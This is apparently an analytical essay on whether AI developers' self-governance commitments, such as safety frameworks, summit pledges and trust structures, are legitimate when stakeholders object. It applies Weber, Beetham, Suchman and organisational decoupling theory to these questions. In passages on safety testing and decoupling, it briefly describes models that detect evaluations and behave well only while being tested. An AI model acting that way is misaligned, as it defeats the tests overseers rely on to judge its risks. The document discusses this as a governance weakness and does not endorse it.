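# The Legitimacy of AI Developers' Self-Governance Commitments When Stakeholders Object

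## What AI developers have promised and who objects

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, write many of the rules they work under. They publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release, sign pledges at government summits and forbid some uses of their products. A few have adopted unusual ownership structures meant to keep investors from deciding everything. A self-governance commitment is a rule that a developer sets for itself and announces publicly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from courtroom sentencing tools to European law, and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

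Stakeholders, meaning anyone who affects a developer or is affected by it, often dispute these commitments. Some want stricter rules, some doubt that the company follows the rules it has, and some deny that a private company should be making such decisions at all. These disputes put the developer's legitimacy at risk, where legitimacy is a given audience's judgement that the developer's power and conduct are proper.

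### Four kinds of commitment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic released one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR.

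Developers also sign pledges, usually jointly and with a government as host. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, records a Chinese counterpart signed by 17 companies in December 2024.

Usage restrictions limit what customers may do with a model or what the developer will build. Most companies publish an acceptable use policy. The best-known restriction on a developer's own work is Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which followed staff protests over Project Maven, a US military programme.

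Some AI developers have ownership structures that place some authority outside the ordinary chain of shareholders and managers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Anthropic expanded the trust's powers in April 2026 by revising its safety framework, which the company can revise again. The trust can now request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

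### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer applies a stated safeguard if a test shows that a model has reached a stated capability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that found this ability would add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

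The capability threshold comes first. It marks the point in a threat model, a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe, where existing precautions stop being enough. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic set one weapons threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" for models that would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" for models that would open a new route to such harm. Most developers define thresholds in words, although xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

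Developers then test their models before release, and often during training and after release. A careless test makes a model look safer than it is, so seven of the twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below the real threshold to leave time to prepare. Testing has become less dependable because models now more often detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

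The frameworks mainly require two kinds of safeguards: security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, and limits on what users can get the released model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, the company may have to halt the model's release or development. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so developers do sometimes follow the frameworks as written.

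Whoever decides whether a model has reached a threshold nearly always works for the developer. At NVIDIA, a business unit leader must approve a model with the second-highest risk score, and a committee such as the company's AI ethics committee must approve one with the highest. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same statement that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

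The developer can also change the document. All twelve policies provide for updates, and METR's index of company policies lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 to 3.4. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developers still choose its thresholds.

### How large the developers have become

OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. According to the company's disclosures, collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), that number rose to 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026. More than 100 million people now pay for it, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported in December.

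Revenue has risen faster still. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A year earlier, it took in $1.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times the year-earlier figure, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company closed the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

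Governments have come to depend on the same firms. The Pentagon's internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. By then 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used it, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They use it mostly for unclassified paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

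On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required. He added that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a self-governance commitment in its most basic form, and a shareholder, a minister and a worried engineer would each have reason to interpret it differently.

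### Who objects, and with what leverage

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) sorts the challengers in 43 disputes over AI into affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. Disputes over developers' promises also involve investors, rival firms and governments acting as customers.

| Stakeholder | What they usually want | Main leverage |
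|---|---|---|
| Employees | A say over contracts and releases | Petitions, refusal to work on a project, resignation |
| Former staff | Freedom to disclose risks; proof that promises are kept | Public disclosure, evidence to courts and legislators |
| Users and business customers | Reliable products; redress for harm | Custom, complaints, lawsuits |
| Investors | Returns that justify the spending | Capital, and votes where their shares carry them |
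| Governments as buyers | Use of the models on their own terms | Procurement |
| Governments as lawmakers and regulators | Information about risks and control over them | Law, investigations, fines |
| Campaign groups | Redress, tighter limits or a halt to development | Litigation, protest, publicity |
| The public | Safety, and a voice in decisions that affect them | Elections, local opposition to data centres, custom |
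| Rival developers | Assurance that others bear the same costs | Matching a commitment or abandoning it |

Employees can put strong pressure on their employers because they are hard to replace, but they lose this leverage if the talent shortage ends. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) attributes the success of their activism to a coherent culture among AI workers and high demand for a limited supply of talent. It cites the 2018 campaign against Project Maven as a leading example.

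People who leave a company, or speak against it from inside, have been in a weaker position. In 2024, current and former employees of several developers signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Whistleblower law generally protects reports of misconduct or illegality, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Senate Bill 53 should narrow that gap for large developers in California by requiring them to comply with the frameworks they publish.

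A government that buys AI can act faster than one that legislates. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic. When Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use, the administration labelled it a supply-chain risk, which the company is fighting in court. As a result, Claude is missing from the Pentagon's portal, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT Mil e Grok entrano nel Pentagono*. Exclusion and the official label are the larger part of the penalty, since $200 million is little more than one per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

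Regulators can fine a company without changing its behaviour. Pi and colleagues note that the facial recognition firm Clearview AI has not complied with European privacy fines because it has no establishment or assets in the European Union. Local campaigners have sometimes had more success with narrower targets, blocking data centres in Indiana and Missouri.

Investors have less power than they appear to, because many of them cannot easily sell their shares. An analytics firm quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) estimated that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds hold a stock because it belongs to an index, regardless of the company's safety policy. The doubts investors voiced that autumn were about debt and spending.

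Rivals also matter because one company's release can loosen another company's promise. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by reference to what competitors have already released.

### Too weak, not kept, or not theirs to make

Critics who attack the same commitment may be making quite different complaints, and a reply to one can leave the others untouched.

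Some critics argue that the promise is too weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, scored the twelve published frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already found among its peers would reach 54 per cent, three times the median score. Bengio and colleagues note that risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk, which AI frameworks typically lack.

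Others say that developers do not keep their promises. This is hard to establish from outside a company and, as Homewood and colleagues stress, often from inside, because directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know whether the responsible team followed the framework. As a remedy, they examine compliance reviews, in which an independent party checks the company's conduct against its own policy. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the policy is good enough to control the risk. A company could pass a compliance review even if its framework contained very few requirements.

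Both complaints are partly about vagueness, since nobody can show that a company broke a commitment whose meaning is uncertain. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and candidly reported several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and, in the new version of the policy, extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Such disclosure is useful, but it leaves the same organisation to find the breach, judge how serious it is and rewrite the rule.

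The remaining objection is that the company has no right to decide the matter alone, even if its promise is strict and it keeps it faithfully. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) raises this objection to the document that sets out Anthropic's principles for its models' behaviour. Defenders reply that someone has to decide and that Anthropic at least does so thoughtfully and openly. Abiri answers that openness is not democratic authorisation: "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) extends the argument to firms that adopt features of public institutions, such as appeals and written constitutions. These features may make decisions fairer, but the firms' authority still does not come from the consent of the people they govern.

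The strength of this objection depends on what the company is deciding. Few people would want a vote on the tone of a chatbot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places the problem "after a certain stage of development", when a private actor makes decisions that could affect all of humanity, but accepts that corporate projects are the most feasible because they already exist. Rost points out that the laboratories write the commitments and choose the criteria, and that under such voluntary arrangements no institution can compel a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a release. Governments can make the same complaint about a company's restrictions. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier may set limits on a military customer.

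### Telling an answer from a delay

A developer addresses a conflict when it changes the disputed practice or gives the objectors a means of enforcing a change. It contains the conflict when it quiets, diverts or delays the objection but leaves the practice, and the power to decide it, as they were. Containment need not involve bad faith, since a developer may sincerely expect a consultation to help and still end up with the same product and the same people in charge.

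The difference can take years to show. Pi and colleagues identify six kinds of institutional response, including strategic concession or delay, and find that challengers' success is often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage and to keep up the pressure after a victory is announced. Google withdrew from the contract its staff opposed in 2018, which changed the disputed practice. Whether its wider promise about weapons also addressed the conflict depends on who could hold the company to it afterwards.

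In any dispute over an AI developer's commitments, the first question is what changed, either in the disputed practice or in who can enforce a change. A new document, committee or title counts only if it stops a release, ends a contract or allows someone outside management to do either.

The other question is which audiences came to think better of the developer and which came to think worse of it, since a refusal that reassures a company's engineers may alarm its largest government customer. Resignations, cancelled contracts and court rulings are fairly direct evidence of what an audience thinks, but sales are poor evidence because people keep using products made by companies they distrust.

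## What makes an organisation legitimate, and what a change in its power does

A resignation or a cancelled contract shows that somebody has turned against a developer. Whether the developer has lost legitimacy depends on what legitimacy is, and sociologists have long disagreed about that. Max Weber held that it rests on people's beliefs. Later writers added rules, public acts of consent, self-interest and habit, and their models lead to different expectations about a company that becomes very powerful or comes under the power of someone stronger.

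### Belief, rules and consent

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his will despite resistance. Authority is narrower, existing only where people obey a command because they accept a duty to obey, whatever they think of its content. Habit, affection and material advantage encourage obedience, but Weber thought them too unreliable, even in combination, to sustain a system of authority. In every such system, those in authority therefore also try to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy.

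Weber distinguished three grounds for believing that an authority is legitimate. Under legal authority, people accept that the rules are lawful and that office-holders have the right to give orders under them. Under traditional authority, people treat long-established customs, and the status those customs confer, as sacred. Charismatic authority comes from devotion to an exceptional individual, and it tends to disappear if the leader goes too long without success, above all if the followers stop benefiting. Real cases usually mix the three. An AI developer relies on legal authority when it cites its charter, and on charismatic authority when staff and investors follow a founder.

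Weber did not count market power alone as authority. A big bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel, but it has authority over them only if it can give them orders, supervise the results and expect obedience whatever the orders are. A developer whose customers cannot do without its model has the same kind of market power. Its usage policy comes closer to authority, since the developer monitors compliance and customers must follow whatever the current version requires.

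In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) proposed that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs justify it, which an observer can check against public evidence without surveying what people believe. He rejected Weber's view that power is legitimate whenever people believe it is, and called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Weber's view would imply that a ruler can secure legitimacy with good publicity, and that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor.

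For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Failure | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The powerful acquire and use their power according to established rules | Illegitimacy | Managers release a model that their own policy forbids |
| Beliefs shared by the powerful and those subject to them justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | The policy lets one executive decide a matter that most people think needs public oversight |
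| Those subject to the power show their consent through public acts | Delegitimation | Researchers resign, or customers cancel in protest |

The middle condition is the most demanding. To justify their rules, the powerful need a source of authority that people recognise, the qualities their role requires and an arrangement that serves a general interest. A legitimacy deficit can also appear when neither the rules nor people's beliefs have changed. Beetham's example is Britain's first-past-the-post electoral system. Voters still believed in representation, but the seats won increasingly diverged from the votes cast, which made the system vulnerable even before anyone took advantage of it.

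Consent, by contrast, does not require sincerity. Someone who signs a contract purely for the money still takes on an obligation, and still gives the powerful evidence of consent to show third parties. For Beetham, each society's conventions settle which acts express consent and to what, and few people would say that someone who subscribes to a chatbot has agreed to the company's policy on dangerous models.

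### Interest, morality and habit

Beetham wrote mainly about states and other settings that people cannot easily leave. Companies deal with audiences that have more choice. Management scholars have mostly taken their definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 article *Managing Legitimacy*. Suchman defines it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. Bitektine and Haack, in *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy* (2015), say that the research converges on this definition.

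Suchman divided legitimacy by the reason an audience has for granting it. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a customer finds the model useful or an investor expects a return. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing, whether in its results, procedures, structure or choice of leaders. Cognitive legitimacy involves hardly any judgement. It comes from people finding the organisation easy to understand, or so familiar that they cannot imagine an alternative. Pragmatic legitimacy is the easiest to win and to lose, while cognitive legitimacy takes the longest to acquire and then largely sustains itself.

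A safety framework is chiefly a bid for moral legitimacy, which audiences may judge by incompatible standards. In *Moral Multiplexity*, Reinecke and colleagues ask how an organisation can establish moral legitimacy when several moral frameworks compete. Bitektine and Haack cite a study which found that "Wall Street" and "Main Street" judge the same firm differently because one applies norms from economics and the other from ethics. An ethicist could judge a delayed release responsible while a fund manager judges it careless with shareholders' money, each correctly by their own standards.

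Suchman also distinguished between gaining, keeping and repairing legitimacy. To gain it, a new organisation can conform to what its audiences already want, look for friendlier audiences or try to change what people believe. To keep it, managers watch for shifts in opinion and protect the goodwill they have built. A company that has satisfied its audiences for years may grow complacent and not notice that they have changed. To repair legitimacy after a crisis, managers deny, excuse or justify what happened, then make a visible change such as dismissing an executive or appointing a monitor. The monitor may restore confidence even if the practice does not improve. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling.

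Political scientists also divide the moral judgement by whether it concerns who decides, how they decide or what results. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work for them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process between the two being efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt argued that throughput legitimacy is indispensable but cannot replace either of the others.

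AI developers' commitments mostly concern throughput. Tests, risk reports and outside reviews are all about how a company reaches its decisions. When developers promise medical discoveries or economic growth, they appeal to output. They offer the public very little input, and if Schmidt's argument holds for companies as well as for the EU, more thorough reporting will not make up for that. Developers offer less input than the EU, which has an elected parliament.

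### Why apparent acceptance can collapse

In all these models, an observer needs to know what people accept, but people may not say. Bitektine and Haack distinguish two things that are usually both called legitimacy. Propriety is an individual's own judgement that an organisation is acting appropriately. Validity is the apparent consensus in a group or society that it is. Each person also forms a belief about that consensus from peers, the media, regulators and courts, and this belief can differ from their own judgement.

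Validity largely maintains itself in stable periods. Most people adopt the prevailing judgement because it saves effort. Those who think the matter through tend to apply the usual standards and reach the usual answer. The few who disagree may keep quiet because they fear punishment or ostracism, or because someone rewards their silence. Bitektine and Haack give the example of Enron's auditor, whose silence the company could buy with fees. Outsiders then hear only agreement, which strengthens the apparent consensus. *Legitimacy Revisited*, by Haack, Schilke and Zucker, later refined the distinction by separating validity from consensus, the extent to which people's private judgements agree.

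Apparent acceptance can therefore disappear much faster than opinions change. Suppose ten engineers all privately think a release is improper. The first will object whatever happens, the second will object once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up objecting. But if the second engineer waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first objects, even though all ten still think the release is improper. An outsider could hardly have predicted whether one engineer would object or all ten.

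A scandal or a change in the law can remove a reason for silence, so that everyone it kept quiet can object. Their objections attract coverage, which makes the consensus look doubtful and leads people who had never considered the matter to judge for themselves. But Bitektine and Haack point out that people who lose interest in a controversy are likely to return to the established judgement, and that some issues flare up repeatedly with no lasting result. A week of hostile headlines is therefore weak evidence that a developer has lost legitimacy for good. Because critics may have been keeping quiet, years of calm are also weak evidence that the developer was legitimate in the first place.

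### Power, and whose objections count

The management scholar Keith Davis linked legitimacy to power. His "iron law of responsibility", which *The Law of Long-Run Self-Interest, or the Iron Law of Responsibility* records from a 1971 book by Davis and Robert Blomstrom, holds that people who use power in ways society considers irresponsible tend to lose it in the long run. The law is hard to test because it doesn't specify how long this takes, so an irresponsible company that is still powerful after twenty years does not disprove it.

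Beetham explains the mechanism, which Davis's one-sentence version leaves out. People obey partly because they think they ought to and partly because of incentives and sanctions. When their sense of obligation weakens, the powerful must rely more on incentives and sanctions, which take more resources to maintain, and people cooperate less well. Power that rests on force alone can also collapse quickly once people think no one is willing to use that force, as happened in Eastern Europe when Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene.

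In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of which stakeholders managers heed when they cannot respond to every objection. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) summarises the model's three attributes. Power is the capacity to bring about an intended outcome, legitimacy is how rightful the claim is by social norms, and urgency is how critical and time-sensitive it is. Managers give more attention to stakeholders in whom they perceive more of these attributes. Stakeholders with all three come first, while those with only one may get no response. Patients harmed by a faulty medical model have a legitimate and urgent claim but little power, so they usually need the support of a court, a regulator or a newspaper.

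In this model, legitimacy belongs to the objector, whereas for Weber, Beetham and Suchman it belongs to the organisation, so a widely accepted company can still face a legitimate complaint. Hopkins and colleagues apply power and urgency to the networks of firms that supply AI models, data and computing, but set legitimacy aside because these networks are so new that law and custom have not settled whose claims are rightful. Managers therefore have considerable freedom to decide whose claims count.

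### What the models predict when power changes

None of these writers had AI developers in mind, so the predictions below are extrapolations from their arguments.

| Model | If a developer becomes much more powerful | If it comes to depend on a stronger party |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | It can neglect outsiders who have no alternative, but still needs its staff to accept its authority | It yields to the other side's bargaining power, without necessarily accepting a duty to obey |
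| Beetham | Its rules now affect more people and need a stronger justification, so a deficit can appear even if it breaks no rule | It comes under pressure to break its own rules, and it loses legitimacy if it does |
| Suchman | Pragmatic and cognitive legitimacy grow with use, while more audiences examine its morals | It courts the stronger party's self-interest and risks moral approval elsewhere |
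| Bitektine and Haack | Critics fall silent as its acceptance looks more settled, so a later break is more sudden | If the stronger party is a government, its public verdict changes what everyone else thinks is acceptable to say |
| Scharpf and Schmidt | People want a say in decisions that now affect them, and good reporting does not satisfy them | Any say that the public has in the developer's rules is worth less, because the real decision lies elsewhere |
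| Davis | It keeps its power only if society considers its conduct responsible | Society begins to expect responsible conduct from the stronger party too |
| Mitchell, Agle and Wood | Weaker objectors get less attention unless they find allies | Managers put the stronger party's urgent demands first |

The models differ most on whether a powerful company can safely ignore its critics. Weber thought that a ruler who was secure enough could drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects. Davis's law implies that such a ruler will tend to lose power in the long run. Beetham's account suggests when each is right. Slave owners and early factory owners managed without legitimacy because they could replace their workers and did not need them to work well. Factory owners began to negotiate once they needed better work and the workers had organised.

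A developer can therefore neglect scattered users for longer than it can neglect the researchers who build its models. It needs the researchers' skill and initiative, which it cannot easily get through threats. If AI systems took over most of that work, the developer would have less reason to keep its staff's approval, and one of the main checks on its conduct would weaken just as its power was growing. Davis's law might still hold, but somebody other than the employees would have to enforce it.

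A developer that depends on a stronger party may also be unable to satisfy that party and everyone else at once. Suppose a government department provides half of a company's revenue and demands that the company drop a published restriction. If the company complies, it breaks its own rule, and some audiences will hold that against it even if it had no realistic choice. If it refuses, it may lose the contract but gain the admiration of its staff and users. Its power would then fall while its legitimacy rose, which Davis's law gives no reason to expect.

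### One firm, two verdicts

Suchman's and Beetham's models can lead to different judgements of the same company's legitimacy. Northgate, an invented AI developer with two million users, publishes a rule that it will not release any model that fails its safety test, and that the chief executive decides whether a model has failed. Over four years the company grows to 20 million users, and hospitals and tax offices come to depend on it. The rule stays the same and Northgate always follows it, once abandoning a model that had cost a great deal to train.

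On Suchman's model, Northgate is more legitimate than ever. It has gained pragmatic legitimacy because ten times as many people find it useful, and cognitive legitimacy because hospital staff now take it for granted. Its moral legitimacy has probably risen too, because it kept a costly promise. Its task now is to keep its legitimacy rather than gain it, so the chief executive would be sensible to watch public opinion and protect the company's reputation for keeping its word.

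Northgate does less well by Beetham's conditions. It meets the condition on rules, which for Beetham include conventions that people have come to rely on as well as laws. It only partly meets the condition on consent, because the hospitals signed contracts but their patients did not. Its main problem is justification. When the company was small, most people would have agreed that a business may decide when its own product is ready, because anyone who disliked the decision could go elsewhere. The same people also believe that someone who decides a matter of public safety should answer to the public. Now that the company has grown, the chief executive's decision is a matter of public safety, so the second belief applies instead of the first. This gives Northgate a legitimacy deficit, even though it has broken no promise, nobody's beliefs have changed and nobody has complained.

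The verdicts also lead to different remedies. Under Suchman's analysis, Northgate need only stay alert. To close the deficit, it would have to change who decides, for example by letting an outside body block a release.

Suchman's and Beetham's accounts may eventually agree about Northgate. If a released model later injures patients, people may ask why one executive was in charge, and Northgate's moral legitimacy would then fall in Suchman's terms too. Beetham's account has the advantage of identifying the weakness beforehand, but its drawback is that somebody must decide which of a society's beliefs applies. An admirer of private enterprise could reply that the first belief still covers Northgate, since the hospitals remain free to buy from a competitor, and Beetham offers no authority to settle the dispute. A good first step would be to examine how easily customers could switch in practice.

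### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

All of these models are mainly descriptive, in that they concern whether people accept an organisation's power and what follows if they do. A normative account concerns whether people ought to accept it. Many philosophers regard the normative question as the important one, and object that sociologists have emptied "legitimacy" of its meaning. Beetham quotes the political theorist John Schaar, who complained in 1969 that the new definitions "dissolve legitimacy into belief or opinion". On such a definition, a company that deceived the public thoroughly enough would be as legitimate as one that had earned its trust.

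The usual reply is that normative and descriptive accounts of legitimacy serve different purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, political realists object that a strictly normative concept is of limited use for understanding how rulers come to be accepted. For example, proving that a company has no right to its power would not show whether its engineers will resign. Descriptive findings also show the limits of what reformers can achieve, since an arrangement that is ideal in theory may fail if the people living under it reject it.

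Beetham partly answers the objection about deception, because his conditions depend on more than opinion. A company that secretly breaks its own rules is still breaking them, even if everybody admires it. But he judges the rules themselves by the beliefs of the society in question. He writes that in most historical periods women's domestic work took place within a legitimate relationship, because men and women shared the beliefs that justified it. Few readers today would conclude that women ought to have accepted that relationship. Similarly, evidence that the public accepts a developer's power to decide cannot show that the developer should have it.

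### Sociological legitimacy applied to AI

Recent writers have begun to apply these ideas to AI itself. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* sides with Beetham against engineers, who tend to assume that people will accept a system if it works well and behaves safely. Abiri separates alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what gives anyone the right to set them, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a political crisis.

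Social media is the main precedent. Platforms gave people far more access to information and far more opportunity to be heard, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should control the conditions of online speech. Abiri describes the result as a crisis in which the platforms risked losing users and facing heavier regulation. This is convincing evidence that usefulness does not guarantee moral approval. It is weaker evidence for Davis, because it shows only that the platforms risked losing power, not that they lost it.

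Abiri also distinguishes "thin" legality, the outward forms of law, from "thick" legality, in which a political community writes the rules and can challenge how officials apply them. Public, stable and consistently applied rules add some legitimacy on their own. In a Chinese survey that Abiri cites, people regarded policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when the policies followed legal form, without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. Fair treatment, such as giving people a hearing, had a larger effect. A developer could therefore expect to gain some legitimacy merely by publishing a well-drafted safety framework, though legal form alone may be less likely to satisfy people in a democracy.

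Other work considers people's trust in AI systems as well as in the companies that develop them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI gains legitimacy when people delegate their judgement to it, encouraged by its apparent neutrality and evident efficiency, and calls these foundations brittle. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that a machine's output can acquire authority just because an organisation's rules require staff to follow it. That authority does not show whether anyone thinks the rules are appropriate. A nurse who follows a model's recommendation because the hospital requires it has expressed no opinion about the developer, so heavy use is even weaker evidence of legitimacy when an employer has chosen the system.

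Abiri offers three principles for putting this right. Integration means that institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures or supervised professional bodies, should write the important rules. Familiarity means that people can find and understand the rules and rely on them to stay reasonably stable. Contestation means that someone affected by a decision can have an impartial body reconsider it, with a remedy if it was wrong.

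Developers' safety frameworks do best on familiarity because companies publish them, although frequent revisions make them hard for outsiders to follow. They do worse on integration because the companies write them. They do worst on contestation because a purely voluntary framework provides no impartial body to appeal to when someone thinks a developer has misjudged a model's risks.

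## How organisations respond to opposition without changing

People who object to a developer's decision and have no impartial body to appeal to must complain to the company itself. Most companies respond, because silence looks bad. They publish a policy, appoint a committee, invite their critics to a meeting or defend their current arrangements. Sociologists have studied such responses since the 1940s, mostly in government agencies, schools and manufacturing firms, and have described several ways an organisation can respond at length without changing the disputed practice.

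### Keeping the policy apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt departments, plans and procedures that do little for efficiency. They do so because people share beliefs about what a properly run organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a safety officer. Adopting these things brings an organisation legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help it do its work. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without testing them, although they may be true.

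The difficulty starts when an adopted rule gets in the way of the work. Suppose a company requires every model to pass a safety test, and a model fails shortly before its launch. Obeying the rule would lose the company sales, but repealing it would damage its reputation. The company can avoid both by decoupling its policy from its practice. The rule stays in the published policy, while managers leave the decision to a team's professional judgement and do not ask how the team reached it. They also keep goals vague and count activity instead of results, as a school does when it reports how many pupils it has taught but not what they learned. *Institutionalized Organizations* describes this as reducing internal coordination and control to maintain legitimacy.

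Decoupling lasts only while nobody compares the rule with the practice, so organisations avoid close inspection, and outsiders often help them do so. Meyer and Rowan described a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and doing their job. Inspecting a colleague's work closely would imply an accusation and might also embarrass the inspector, so evaluation becomes ceremonial. This can happen without anyone lying, since executives may sincerely believe that the safety team is managing the risks, while the safety team believes that executives act on its reports. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues examined would threaten this arrangement.

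Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described a second kind of decoupling, in which staff carry out a policy in full without achieving its purpose. A compliance review would miss this means-ends decoupling, unlike the kind Meyer and Rowan had emphasised, in which staff do not carry out the policy. Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because auditors, regulators and funders increasingly ask for proof of implementation, and having an unused policy has become risky. Organisations respond by adding specialists, reports and reforms, some of which divert money and attention from the original goal.

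An AI developer could run every test in its safety framework on schedule and still release a dangerous model, if the model detected the tests and behaved well only during them. The company would have kept its promise and might not even know that the policy had failed, which makes this kind of failure harder to contest than a broken rule.

### Giving critics a seat

Another response is cooptation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. Philip Selznick described it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created the authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods and develop a poor region of the American South. The authority faced powerful local interests, and Selznick used the word cooptation for what happened after its leaders announced that they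 would work through the valley's own institutions.

Selznick found that the authority did this in two different ways. It handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. These groups could have done the authority serious harm, and they gained real power in exchange for their support. Under their influence, the authority cut back public ownership of the land around its reservoirs and sided against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. He called this informal cooptation.

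The authority also encouraged local farmers to form associations that helped run its fertiliser trials. The members helped administer the programme and made it look democratic, but officials kept control of the important decisions. This is formal cooptation, which gives outsiders a share of the responsibility for a policy but no power over it.

Organisations tend to publicise the arrangements that give outsiders less influence. An organisation whose right to decide is in doubt wants the public to see who has joined its committees. If it has given way to a strong interest group, it has good reason to keep quiet, because admitting this would cast doubt on its independence. An AI developer's published list of advisers is therefore poor evidence of who influences it. A decision that the advisers changed against management's wishes would be better evidence.

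Selznick's case also shows that sharing power is not a reliable remedy. The authority changed its policies in response to outside pressure, but in ways that hurt people too weak to apply any. Similarly, a developer that let its largest customer rewrite its release policy would address that customer's objection but might strengthen everyone else's.

### Claiming authority

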